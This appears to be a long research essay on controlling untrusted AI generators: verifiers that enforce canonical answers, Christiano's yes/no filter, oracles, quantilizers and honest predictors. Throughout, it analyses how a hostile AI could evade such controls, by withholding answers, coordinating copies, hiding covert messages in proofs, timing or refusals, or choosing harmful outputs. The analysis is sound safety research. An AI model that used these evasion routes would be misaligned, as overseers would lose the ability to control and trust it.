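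Recent experiments with AI have measured the effect of advice rather than this kind of control. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The researchers recruited 600 people, a quarter of them as advisers, and kept 572 after exclusions. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed what they did with the money.

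In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent. The researchers had classed one option as the best and others as harmful, and recorded whether each person's favourite moved towards the best option or away from it. They concluded that AI can manipulate people's decisions.

In both experiments, people knew their options before the conversation, and the AI could only try to change their minds. A proposer in the setter model doesn't need to do that, since the company accepts 8 months while still thinking 5 would be best. To test this directly, researchers could give an AI a fixed set of verified programs, vary which ones it shows to each participant, and measure how far participants' choices fall short of the best program in the full set.

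## Can a verifier insist on one particular answer?

A company that asks an AI for ten programs, one for each retention period, still leaves it to decide everything else about them. A user can go further and lay down a rule, before the generator runs, under which only one output passes. That output is the canonical answer. In the remainder problem, "the smallest" leaves only 1. (Jaeger and Hardin's complete specifications of programs follow the same idea.)

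This rule is easy to enforce for numbers below 24, because the verifier can test every smaller number itself. For proofs, a natural rule is to accept only the shortest valid proof, breaking ties alphabetically. But there are almost 2^n strings shorter than a proof of n bits, and any of them might also be a proof. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* thought checking more than about 2^70 strings was impractical. Beyond that, the user needs help from the generator, which may prefer a different answer.

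### Spelling out an answer with yes-or-no questions

Christiano's proposal in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* puts a filter between the generator and the user. The user asks whether there is an answer with a certain property. The generator sends an answer to the filter, which checks it and tells the user only "yes" or "no". Each question goes to a fresh copy of the generator. The user first asks about the answer's length, starting from one symbol, then works it out one symbol at a time.

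Suppose the user wants an answer to the remainder problem in binary and has excluded the answer 1, which would end the search at the first question.

| Question | Answers a copy could submit | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an answer with one digit? | None | No |
| With two digits? | None | No |
| With three digits? | 101 (5) or 111 (7) | Yes |
| Three digits, beginning with 0? | None | No |
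| Beginning with 10? | 101 | Yes |
| Beginning with 100? | None | No |

The answer must therefore be 101 in binary, or 5. The copy that got the third question might have submitted 7, but the user would still have seen "yes". The commenter jimrandomh, who had warned about an answer optimized against the user, described the remedy as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

A copy can't fake a "yes", because the filter accepts only correct answers, but it can fake a "no" by withholding a correct answer. Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this. The user rewards a copy for every "yes" and punishes it for every "no", so a copy that cares about reward and punishment more than anything else will submit an answer whenever it can.

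The result is the first answer the copies can find, which may not be the first that exists. Christiano thought a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann Hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted they could show that their proof was the shortest.

### Eighty questions instead of two trillion

This procedure takes about two questions per bit, one for the length and one for the bit. A trillion-bit proof would need two trillion questions. If each reply took ten minutes, the delay Christiano suggested, the user would wait 38 million years.

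Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough. The user finds the length with the first 40, by repeated halving. The user asks whether there is a proof of at most 500 billion bits, then tries 250 or 750 billion depending on the reply, and so on. Forty halvings are enough because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

The other 40 use an idea from the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. As Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) recount in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, the two asked whether some search problems are hard because they have so many solutions. Valiant and Vazirani showed that problems with a single solution are essentially just as hard. Their method adds random constraints until only one solution is likely to remain.

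Each constraint rules out about half of all possible strings, so about N / 2^k of N solutions satisfy all k constraints. A constraint can be as simple as requiring certain digits to add up to an even number. The table applies three such constraints, one after another, to all eight answers to the remainder problem, each written as five binary digits (17 is 10001).

| Added constraint | Answers left |
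|---|---|
| None | 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 |
| The third and fourth digits have an even sum | 1, 7, 17, 23 |
| The first and fourth digits have an odd sum | 7, 17 |
| The first, second and fifth digits have an even sum | 17 |

Random constraints seldom halve the list exactly, and they may remove every answer, so the user has to search for the largest number of constraints that some answer can satisfy. For a proof of a trillion bits, this number is at most about a trillion, so a binary search finds it in another 40 questions. The user then asks for the whole proof, and the filter lets it through because only one proof the generator can find satisfies all the constraints. At ten minutes each, the 80 questions take about 13 hours. The user gets a random proof of the shortest length instead of the alphabetically first one.

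### How a false "no" brings the choice back

In the first version, three false replies are enough to change the answer from 5 to 23. The copies withhold the answers with three and four binary digits, so the user moves on to five digits. When the user asks for an answer beginning with 100, the next copy withholds 17 and 19. The only five-digit answer left is 10111, which is 23.

False replies also defeat the random constraints. If the copies pretend that no answer satisfies all three constraints in the table, the user stops at two, and the last copy can choose between 7 and 17. In a larger problem, stopping 20 constraints too early would leave about a million answers to choose from.

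In the replies to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the main dispute was whether the copies would do this. Yudkowsky argued that copies could cooperate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do in the same situation. Vladimir Nesov suggested thinking of them as making one joint decision, in which case many small questions are no safer than a single large one. Christiano replied that a copy that cares most about its own reward gains nothing by sacrificing itself for the others. Jimrandomh agreed that this follows from the assumptions but doubted that a real AI would meet them, since it might expect to undo its punishment after taking control.

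Christiano conceded in an edit that the argument needed a way to prove what a rational agent will do, which nobody had. About two years later, the commenter Wei Dai raised another difficulty, which is that the copies might commit to cooperating before any of them knows whether it will be the one that must accept punishment. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* contains the thought experiment behind this objection. One agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a digit of π decides which of them controls the universe. Whoever gets control can make 10^10 of its own product or 10^20 of the other's. Before they know the digit, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will hand over control, since an even chance of 10^20 is far better than an even chance of 10^10.

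Christiano answered, "This scheme doesn't work."

The objections concern the copies' motives, and Christiano's procedure needs assumptions about motives only because a copy can answer "no" without proving it. A later post, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, suggests requiring a proof for each "no". A copy that withheld 17 and 19 would then have to prove that no answer begins with 100, which it couldn't do because the claim is false. It could still stop the procedure by failing to give a proof, but it couldn't steer the procedure to 23.

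### Proving that an answer comes first

A "yes" comes with its own evidence, but a "no" is a claim about every possible answer. An interactive proof can sometimes establish a "no" without checking every answer. The verifier questions the generator, often over several rounds, and uses random numbers that the generator can't predict.

Goldwasser and colleagues use interactive proofs to define what it means to enforce a canonical answer. A problem has a pseudo-deterministic proof if every input x that has a solution has one particular solution s(x), and a reasonably fast verifier meets these conditions:

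- An honest generator can get the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever the generator does, the verifier outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.
- If x has no solution, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the generator does.

The user can make the chance of error as small as they like by repeating the procedure. Whatever its motives, a dishonest generator can then realistically only give the canonical answer or be rejected.

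Goldwasser and colleagues show that a verifier can insist on one particular answer for graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if you can match their points so that joined points always correspond to joined points. There may be many ways to do this. For example, two squares match in eight ways, because a corner A of the first can go to any of the second's four corners, and A's neighbour B can then go to either of that corner's neighbours.

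The canonical matching sends A to the lowest number possible, then B to the lowest number still possible, and so on. Here it sends A to 1, B to 3, C to 2 and D to 4. The generator has to prove that B could not have gone to 2. To test this, the verifier colours A and 1 red and B and 2 blue, and the generator claims that the coloured squares don't match.

The verifier secretly picks one of the two coloured squares, shuffles its corners and asks the generator which square it picked. An honest generator can always tell, because red and blue are neighbours in the first square but not in the second. If the squares did match, the shuffled copies would look the same and the generator could only guess. It would pass 20 such tests about once in a million attempts. Squares are easy to compare at a glance, but the same test works on graphs where deciding whether they match is hard.

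Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version in which the generator may return any matching, but must describe all the symmetries of the first graph and prove that the description is complete. The verifier can then convert any matching into the canonical one, so the generator's choice does not affect the result.

### Why the general case is probably out of reach

Finding a proof of limited length is an NP-complete problem. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A polynomial-time method for solving any one of these problems would give a polynomial-time method for all of them. SAT, which asks for true-or-false settings that make a logical formula true, is also NP-complete. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a special case of SAT.

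Goldwasser and colleagues prove that pseudo-deterministic proofs with a fixed number of rounds are unlikely to exist for any NP-complete problem. If SAT had such a proof, a verifier given two formulas, X and Y, could ask for the canonical settings that satisfy "X or Y". The formula those settings satisfy is the winner, and a fixed rule breaks the tie if they satisfy both. A formula that can't be satisfied therefore never beats one that can.

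Now suppose all the satisfiable formulas of n bits play one another. The average formula loses half its games, so at least one loses half or more. We add that formula to a list, remove it and every formula that beat it, and repeat with the rest until none are left. Each round at least halves the number of formulas left, so the list needs only about n entries. Every satisfiable formula of n bits is either on the list or beats a formula on it.

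To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, you would only have to show that it loses to everything on the list. Interactive proofs of these losses can be turned into written certificates when the number of rounds is fixed. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate that anyone could check using the list and one fixed string of random digits for each formula length.

Such certificates would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of levels of increasingly complicated questions. First-level questions are about whether something exists, such as a proof with at most n symbols. Second-level questions are about whether something exists that works against every response, such as a chess move that leaves the opponent no good reply within a few moves. Each further level adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that every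 level contains questions that can't be expressed at the level below, but under Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption, levels above the third would add no new questions.

Nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast method for finding them. P ≠ NP was still unproven on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes it but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle whether P = NP, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT is still much slower than polynomial time. If P did equal NP, the verifier could find the first proof in polynomial time without the generator's help.

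The theorem covers every possible rule, so replacing "the shortest, then the alphabetically first" with a cleverer rule would not help. But the result applies only to methods that work for every input. A particular theorem may still have a proof that is easy to identify as the first.

### Many rounds, and a very powerful generator

The obstacle disappears if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the problem. To prove that a solution to a SAT problem comes first, the generator can prove that the number of earlier solutions is zero. The verifier checks this count with the sum-check protocol.

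The formula "x and y" is true only if both x and y are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its value is the product xy. Adding up xy over the four possible settings of x and y gives the number of solutions, which is 1. A dishonest generator might claim that the total is 0.

The verifier asks for the total over y as a function of x. The true function is x × 0 + x × 1 = x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the generator must send a different function, such as 1 − 2x. The verifier then picks a random value for x from a million possibilities. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false function has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right at that value. Otherwise the generator must defend another false claim, this time about y alone, with the same odds of escaping detection. Finally, the verifier calculates xy for the values it picked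 and checks the generator's last claim against the result.

Longer formulas give curves instead of straight lines, and two curves can meet at a few more points. There is one round for each variable. The verifier's work remains manageable, but the honest generator has to calculate totals over all settings of the variables. With 100 variables, that means going through 2^100 settings unless the formula allows a shortcut. A generator that can find a good proof may be unable to show that no earlier one exists. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* also notes that this extra work is hard to estimate and might make the approach useless.

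The user can insist on the first answer that exists, but this requirement may be too hard for any generator to meet. If the user instead accepts the first answer the generator reports, they are again relying on the generator's motives.

### Problems where the canonical answer is affordable

Some problems avoid this dilemma. In *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020) study problems that are solvable in polynomial time but still take a lot of work. They look for proofs that the generator can produce in polynomial time and the verifier can check with much less work than solving the problem would take.

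Suppose a factory has a list of possible shifts, each a group of workers, and needs a shift that includes a trained worker for each machine. The canonical answer is the first suitable shift on the list. The generator names a trained worker on that shift for each machine. For every earlier shift, it names a machine that nobody on the shift can run. The verifier only has to look up these names.

Another problem is to pick one number from each of three lists of n numbers so that the three add up to 0. To prove that no such triple exists, the generator picks a prime p and lists every triple whose sum is a multiple of p. Any triple with sum 0 would be on this list, because 0 is a multiple of every prime. The verifier can quickly count the triples whose sum is a multiple of p without examining each one, so it can check that the list is complete. It then checks that none of the listed sums is 0.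 To prove that a triple is the first with sum 0, the generator supplies three such proofs, one each for earlier choices from the first, second and third lists.

Linear programming means maximising a quantity within limits. Suppose a factory can make 10 tonnes of paint a day, at most 6 red and the rest blue, with the same profit on both colours. Any 10-tonne mix within these limits is equally good. If the verifier adds a bonus of 0.001 for each tonne of red, the only optimal plan is 6 tonnes of red and 4 of blue, with a score of 10.006. This is easy to verify, because the total can't contribute more than 10 or the bonus more than 0.006. Goemans and colleagues choose bonuses small enough that they only break ties.

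The last column of the table compares the two amounts of work at size 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Generator's work | Verifier's work | Ratio at size 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable shift, with m entries in the data | m² | m | 10,000 |
| Three numbers that add up to 0 | n² | n^1.5 | 100 |
| Linear programme with d variables and limits | d^2.37 | d² | 30 |
| Triangle in a network whose weights add up to 0 | n³ | n^2.79 | 7 |

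The last two rows depend on how fast computers can multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). Fortnow reports that OpenAI's October release includes a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^2.37 when Goemans and colleagues wrote. The faster method raises the ratio for triangles to about 10. It could lower the ratio for linear programming to as little as 10, because finding a solution may get faster while checking one does not.

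### What the generator can still decide

The generator may have many ways to prove that an answer is canonical. If an earlier shift has nobody trained on three of the machines, the generator can cite any of the three as evidence, and its choice could carry a covert message. The verifier should therefore pass only the answer to the user and withhold the proof.

The generator can also refuse to answer. If the user tolerates one refusal in 100 tasks, the generator can refuse any one of them or none, which gives it 101 options, or 6.7 bits. If the user tolerates up to five, it has about 79 million options, or 26 bits. Refusals can also influence the user's plans. Suppose the company with the customer records asks for a canonical program that keeps them for 5 months and, if it gets no answer, asks for one that keeps them for 8. The generator can get the 8-month program accepted by refusing the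 first request.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls strategic refusal a potentially fatal obstacle. The post suggests giving different AIs problems of varying difficulty and looking for suspicious failures, but this is unreliable when nobody can tell how difficult a problem is. It also suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each possible reply. The company would still have to avoid asking for 8 months after a refusal, and a user who can't foresee a whole project may not be able to write such a plan.

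Timing is easier to control. If a reply can arrive in any of 600 seconds, the generator can send about 9 bits by choosing when to reply. Christiano's filter removes this choice by always reporting after exactly ten minutes and treating a late answer as a "no", but every question then takes ten minutes.

Somebody also has to choose the rule. For the remainder problem, "the smallest" gives 1, "the largest" gives 23, and "the first in alphabetical order" gives 11 if you write the numbers out in English. Goemans and colleagues suggest using canonical answers to stop a central authority from picking cryptographic numbers with a hidden trapdoor. As with the BADA55 curves, this fails if the authority also picks the rule, and the same applies to an AI that helps write the specification.

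Even a rule chosen in good faith may single out a harmful answer. Christiano gives the example of a disease for which almost every cure is also deadly. Harmful answers don't have to be that common, because the canonical answer isn't picked at random. In the earlier example of table-lookup programs, 90% had a safety check that the tests didn't cover. The check takes up space, so the shortest program that passes will probably lack it. If so, a rule that requires the shortest program would select an unsafe one every time.

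## Can short answers, random selection or counterfactual questions make the choice harmless?

When no rule can single out one answer, the user can try to limit the answer's length so the generator has fewer options, select an answer at random, or remove the generator's incentive to misuse its choice. Length limits and random selection restrict what the generator can do, so they work regardless of its goals. Removing the incentive relies on rewards, which work only if training has made the generator pursue them.

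### Answers from a short list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control, and could write at least one message that would get people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list. The user writes the list and leaves out anything that might be dangerous. The strictest list has only "yes" and "no".

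A list of 32 answers limits a covert message to 5 bits. It also limits adversarial selection, because a hostile oracle can make an outcome at most 32 times as likely as a random pick would. The random pick would return any given answer one time in 32, and the oracle can return it every time. But these limits apply to each question separately. Two questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and six allow more than a billion.

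Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the user is confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but the answer they need takes 10 bits. The user could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is safe if the user can check the first half and settle that oracle's reward before asking for the second half. If the user can check only the complete answer, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain from being released.

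A single oracle could do the same over a series of questions if it cared about later rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require it to care only about the reward for its current answer. The 5-bit limit on one answer holds for any oracle, but the safety of a long series of answers depends on the oracle's motives.

An answer can also make itself true. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. For questions with no obvious right answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than a random one. For example, a funder who asks which research project will succeed could pay for both the recommended project and a randomly chosen one, then compare the results.

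### One bit about a theorem

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an even stricter design in a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice suggests asking an AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even this answer to steer events its own way. Alice then proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and the AI submit a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Nobody sees the proof, so it doesn't matter which valid proof the AI chose.

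As in Christiano's scheme, though, the AI can fake a "no" by withholding a proof. If it could prove 20 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark, it could withhold any combination of those proofs, which gives it 2^20, or about a million, possible reports.

Bob agrees that the design might be safe but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, he asks how the answer would save the world. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make powerful AI safe, and says that "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". He estimates that the oracle would advance some fields of mathematics by decades but his own by only a week or a month. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but it could again choose much of the information it sends. It could propose a design for a new AI, prove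 something true about it, and leave a trap in a part the proof doesn't cover.

The mathematics of 2026 supports part of this objection. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali simplified OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two days because they could read it. If they had received only a 1, they would have learned that a faster algorithm for 3-SAT exists but not how it works. Similarly, knowing only that a faster way to multiply matrices exists doesn't let anyone use it.

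But mathematicians already have many statements they could give such an oracle, including the open problems in *Formal Conjectures*. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is far too long to read, so most mathematicians have so far learned little more from it than they would have from a one-bit answer of 1.

The oracle is most useful to people who already have what they need and only want to know whether it is correct. If an untrusted AI had produced the correctness proof for the seL4 microkernel, the kernel's developers would have needed only the verdict, because they had already written the code. The oracle would help anyone with important software that lacks a proof, but it doesn't help Bob, who needs new ideas.

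### Letting chance choose

If the user picks at random from the accepted set, a flaw that is rare in that set will rarely be picked. In the remainder problem, the user can list all eight answers and roll an eight-sided die, so a hostile generator cannot influence the result.

Nobody can list every acceptable program, and a hostile generator asked for a hundred candidates might supply a hundred flawed ones. The user therefore needs candidates from a source they trust, such as human programmers or an older AI, even if most of those candidates fail the check. Suppose 5% of the source's programs pass, and one program in a million has a back door that the verifier can't detect. The user draws programs until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average. At worst, every program with the back door passes, so 20 in a million passing programs have it, or one in 50,000.

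The same reasoning works for scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the possible actions from a trusted source by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Dropping the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the source. With q = 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold.

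The bound covers harms nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on what the harm is. The table applies the bound to the one-in-a-million back door.

| How the user gets a program | Highest possible chance of a back door |
|---|---|
| Any program from the trusted source | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A random one of the 5% that pass the check | 1 in 50,000 |
| A random one of the fastest 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
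| An untrusted AI's choice from 32 random programs | About 1 in 31,000 |
| An untrusted AI's choice from 2^20 random programs | About 65% |

The last two rows come from the selection formula. A hostile AI that chooses from 32 programs can do harm only if one of the 32 is already flawed. So the user can benefit from its judgement at limited risk, as long as the trusted source wrote the programs and the AI only names one of them.

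*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes the appeal of not having to trust any individual action, but raises the question of where a trusted source would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. For programs, this could be a model that imitates careful programmers, restricted to programs that pass the check. But if the untrusted AI is itself that model, the bound only means that the result is not much worse than what the AI would normally write.

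The bound is also weak for tasks that the trusted source can hardly ever do. If only one in a trillion of its attempts would pass, back doors could be up to a trillion times as common among the passing attempts as among all attempts. So random selection protects best when the trusted source could almost do the task without help, and gives almost no protection for something like a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

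As MIRI acknowledges, quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a system has five components and the user picks each from the top 10% of candidates. The harm from any single component rises at most tenfold, but a particular combination of five can become 100,000 (10^5) times as likely. If the user instead picks from the top 10% of complete systems, the increase is still at most tenfold, but this requires a trusted source that can produce complete systems.

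*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simple computer games, using recordings of human play as the trusted source. In each game, the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to make it hop forward without falling. A system trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over.

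Quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human games, did better than the maximisers in all three games. At hopping, the quantilizer that used the top 1% also clearly beat a system that imitated all the human play, but the quantilizers did slightly worse than that system in the other two games. Carey also proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score overstates how good an action is, but that either pure imitation or pure maximising gives a better one when the score understates it.

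### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers but has no reason to manipulate anyone with them. Suppose the user wants to know a company's profit next year, in millions. One episode goes like this:

1. The user states the question and names the source that will later supply the true figure.
2. The oracle writes down a number.
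3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a probability of, say, 1%.
4. If the device doesn't erase it, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward. Only then does the user read the number.
5. If the device does erase it, nobody ever reads the number. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true figure, and rewards the oracle according to how close the number was.

The reward could be minus the square of the error. If the profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a prediction of 5 always loses 25 points, while a prediction of 10 loses either 0 or 100, an average of 50. The oracle gets the highest average reward by honestly reporting the average profit it expects. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule.

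The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't affect the company's profit. Choosing a number to move the share price or influence the user would therefore gain the oracle nothing, and would reduce its reward if the device erased the answer. The scoring rule also leaves the oracle little choice, because only one number has the highest expected reward. That number is in effect a canonical answer, although the user couldn't have calculated it.

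A checker could score an erased proof automatically, but every valid proof would earn the same reward, so the oracle would have no incentive either to return a harmful one or to avoid it.

The oracle can't answer a question unless the truth can be measured after its answer is erased. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first will predict what happens when they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Feedback is also rare and slow. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle gets a reward for about one question in 100, and the reward for a five-year forecast arrives five years later.

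A counterfactual oracle also predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle had no incentive to make it. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those people read.

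This is an advantage for warnings. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. An oracle rewarded for being right after people read its answer might avoid giving such warnings.

Holtman's version of the oracle never erases a real answer. It models an imaginary world in which people always see a blank screen, works out which answer would best predict events there, and shows that answer to real people. But the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

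### What if the oracle wants something else?

A counterfactual oracle is safe only if it wants the reward for accuracy. Suppose training has accidentally produced one that doesn't care about the reward and wants the company to fail. It can write a prediction meant to scare off investors, and there is a 99% chance that people will read it.

The erased answers provide a fair sample, because the oracle writes each answer before the random device decides what to do with it. An oracle that often lies will show large errors in that sample. But one that lies only once, on the question that matters most, has a 99% chance of avoiding the test. If the user accepts only an answer from a list of 32, even this oracle can send at most 5 bits.

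Since 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have been working on an AI that would have no aims, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls Scientist AI. It outputs only its best estimate of a probability, so in principle it can't choose its answer. In practice, someone who receives an estimate of 20% usually can't tell whether the system's best estimate was actually 30%. No verifier can therefore enforce the lack of choice, which depends on how the developers trained the system.

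Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a system called the Predictor on a fixed collection of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. The data also keep claims separate from facts. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so (*AI Safety*, 2026). This is meant to stop the Predictor from just repeating what people say.

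A Predictor could help people who use untrusted generators by estimating how likely a proposed program is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues use its estimates in a "guardrail", which blocks an output if releasing it would raise the estimated risk by too much.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. C has the same role as 1/q has for a quantilizer.

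The proof is short, but it is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few patterns of error do that. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects, so it does not directly favour the dangerous patterns. They have not measured either number or yet produced a complete method for preparing the data.

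Bengio and colleagues argue that even if training accidentally produced a system with aims that nobody rewarded, it would still need the same rare pattern of errors to cause harm. But their argument concerns harms that require many such errors or very large ones, and a single wrong answer about whether a program is safe may be enough for a user to install a harmful one.

An AI also has some choice when its predictions affect events. Suppose a forecast that a bank run is 5% likely would keep customers calm, while a forecast of 90% would lead them to withdraw their money. Either forecast would then be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to separate software that follows explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful one, so that people can inspect how it chooses.

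Restricting the answer format can add some protection if the training fails. If the Predictor must round every probability to the nearest 10%, it has 11 possible answers and can send at most 3.5 bits per question. It could still answer 10% when the real chance that a program will cause harm is 90%.

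## Are proofs safer to accept than programs, and programs than physical designs?

Someone who needs a new program or chip has to accept a much larger output than a "yes" or a rounded probability. The risk depends on what kind of output it is and what they do with it. The table compares proofs, programs and physical designs on five points.

| | Proof | Program | Physical design |
|---|---|---|---|
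| Does the user need the output itself? | Often not, as the verdict may be enough | Yes, to run it | Yes, to build it |
| How much do acceptable outputs differ? | Enormously as texts, but all establish the same theorem | In speed, memory use and any unspecified behaviour | In every physical property that nobody tested |
| Does it act on its own? | No | Yes, when it runs | Yes, once somebody builds it |
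| How much of its effect does the specification cover? | All of it, if the user relies only on the theorem | The specified behaviour, on a model of the computer | Whatever the simulation or test measures |
| Can the user undo a mistake? | Usually, by withdrawing the theorem | They can replace the program but not recall what it sent | Sometimes, at great expense |

Proofs rank safest and physical designs riskiest on all five points, but this assumes that people use each in the usual way.

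### Keeping the verdict and deleting the proof

A mathematician who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true can run the checker, note the verdict and delete the proof, along with anything the AI hid in it. They then rely only on the theorem, which the checker has verified in full. If the checker turns out to be wrong, as it was about the Collatz conjecture, they can withdraw the theorem and whatever they built on it.

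According to Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle known as proof irrelevance. For example, one proof that the remainder problem has an answer might give 5, and another might give 19. Lean treats these proofs as equal, so no later theorem can depend on which one the AI supplied.

A program can't recover the number the AI used either. Lean's reference manual shows Lean rejecting a function that takes a proof that a number exists and returns the number. Lean has an axiom that lets mathematicians refer to "a number with this property". But since Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, the axiom gives the same number whether the AI used 5 or 19, and no program can compute that number from the axiom. Lean's *Propositions* explains that Lean erases proofs when it compiles a program.

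A user who wants the number itself can ask for a number paired with a proof that it has the property. Lean treats the pair containing 5 and the pair containing 19 as different, and a program can use whichever number it receives. The AI's choice therefore matters again, although the mathematics hasn't changed.

Proof irrelevance restricts only Lean code, so anyone who opens the file can still see whether the AI wrote 5 or 19. A Lean source file can also contain code that runs while Lean processes it, such as automation that fills in parts of a proof, so it is sensible to compile an untrusted file on an isolated machine. An exported proof, like the one for the Riemann Hypothesis, contains only finished expressions, with no code to run.

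### When a proof becomes a program

According to Lean's tutorial, for most of the history of mathematics a proof that "for every x, there is a y" usually contained a method for finding y. Constructive proofs still do, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) can turn them into working programs, a process called extraction.

The Rocq manual's example is division with remainder. The theorem is that any whole number a divided by any whole number b above 0 has a quotient and a remainder. Rocq strips out the purely logical parts of the proof and keeps the method, which is to subtract b from a until what is left is smaller than b. Given 173 and 15, the extracted program subtracts 15 eleven times and returns a quotient of 11 and a remainder of 8.

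When a program is extracted from a proof, the AI's choice of proof can affect how long the program takes to run. To divide 10^18 by 3, a program extracted from a proof that uses repeated subtraction would need about 3 × 10^17 subtractions, while one extracted from a proof that follows long division would need about 20 steps. Both would give the same answer. If the theorem allows several results, as when the login manager can list accounts in any order, the choice of proof can also determine which result the program gives.

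An untrusted AI that wrote the extraction settings could also add any code it liked to the program, and the proof would still be valid. These settings let users replace parts of the program with their own code, often to make it faster, and Rocq copies this code in without checking it. The manual warns that even a common replacement, swapping Rocq's unlimited whole numbers for the computer's built-in ones, can go wrong when a number gets too large.

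A correct proof can still mislead people who study it for ideas. Suppose an AI proves that a network protocol is secure, and engineers use the proof's method to design ten more protocols. The checker has confirmed only that the method works for the original protocol. If the AI had several valid methods, it could have picked one that tends to fail for other protocols. Engineers can guard against this by proving each new protocol secure, but they can't prove vaguer lessons they take from the proof, such as which research direction looks promising.

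### Programs have to run

Nobody can use a program without running it, unless they only want its output on a few known inputs. There is always more than one acceptable program, because a method that accepted only one exact piece of code would be useless, as Jaeger and Hardin point out.

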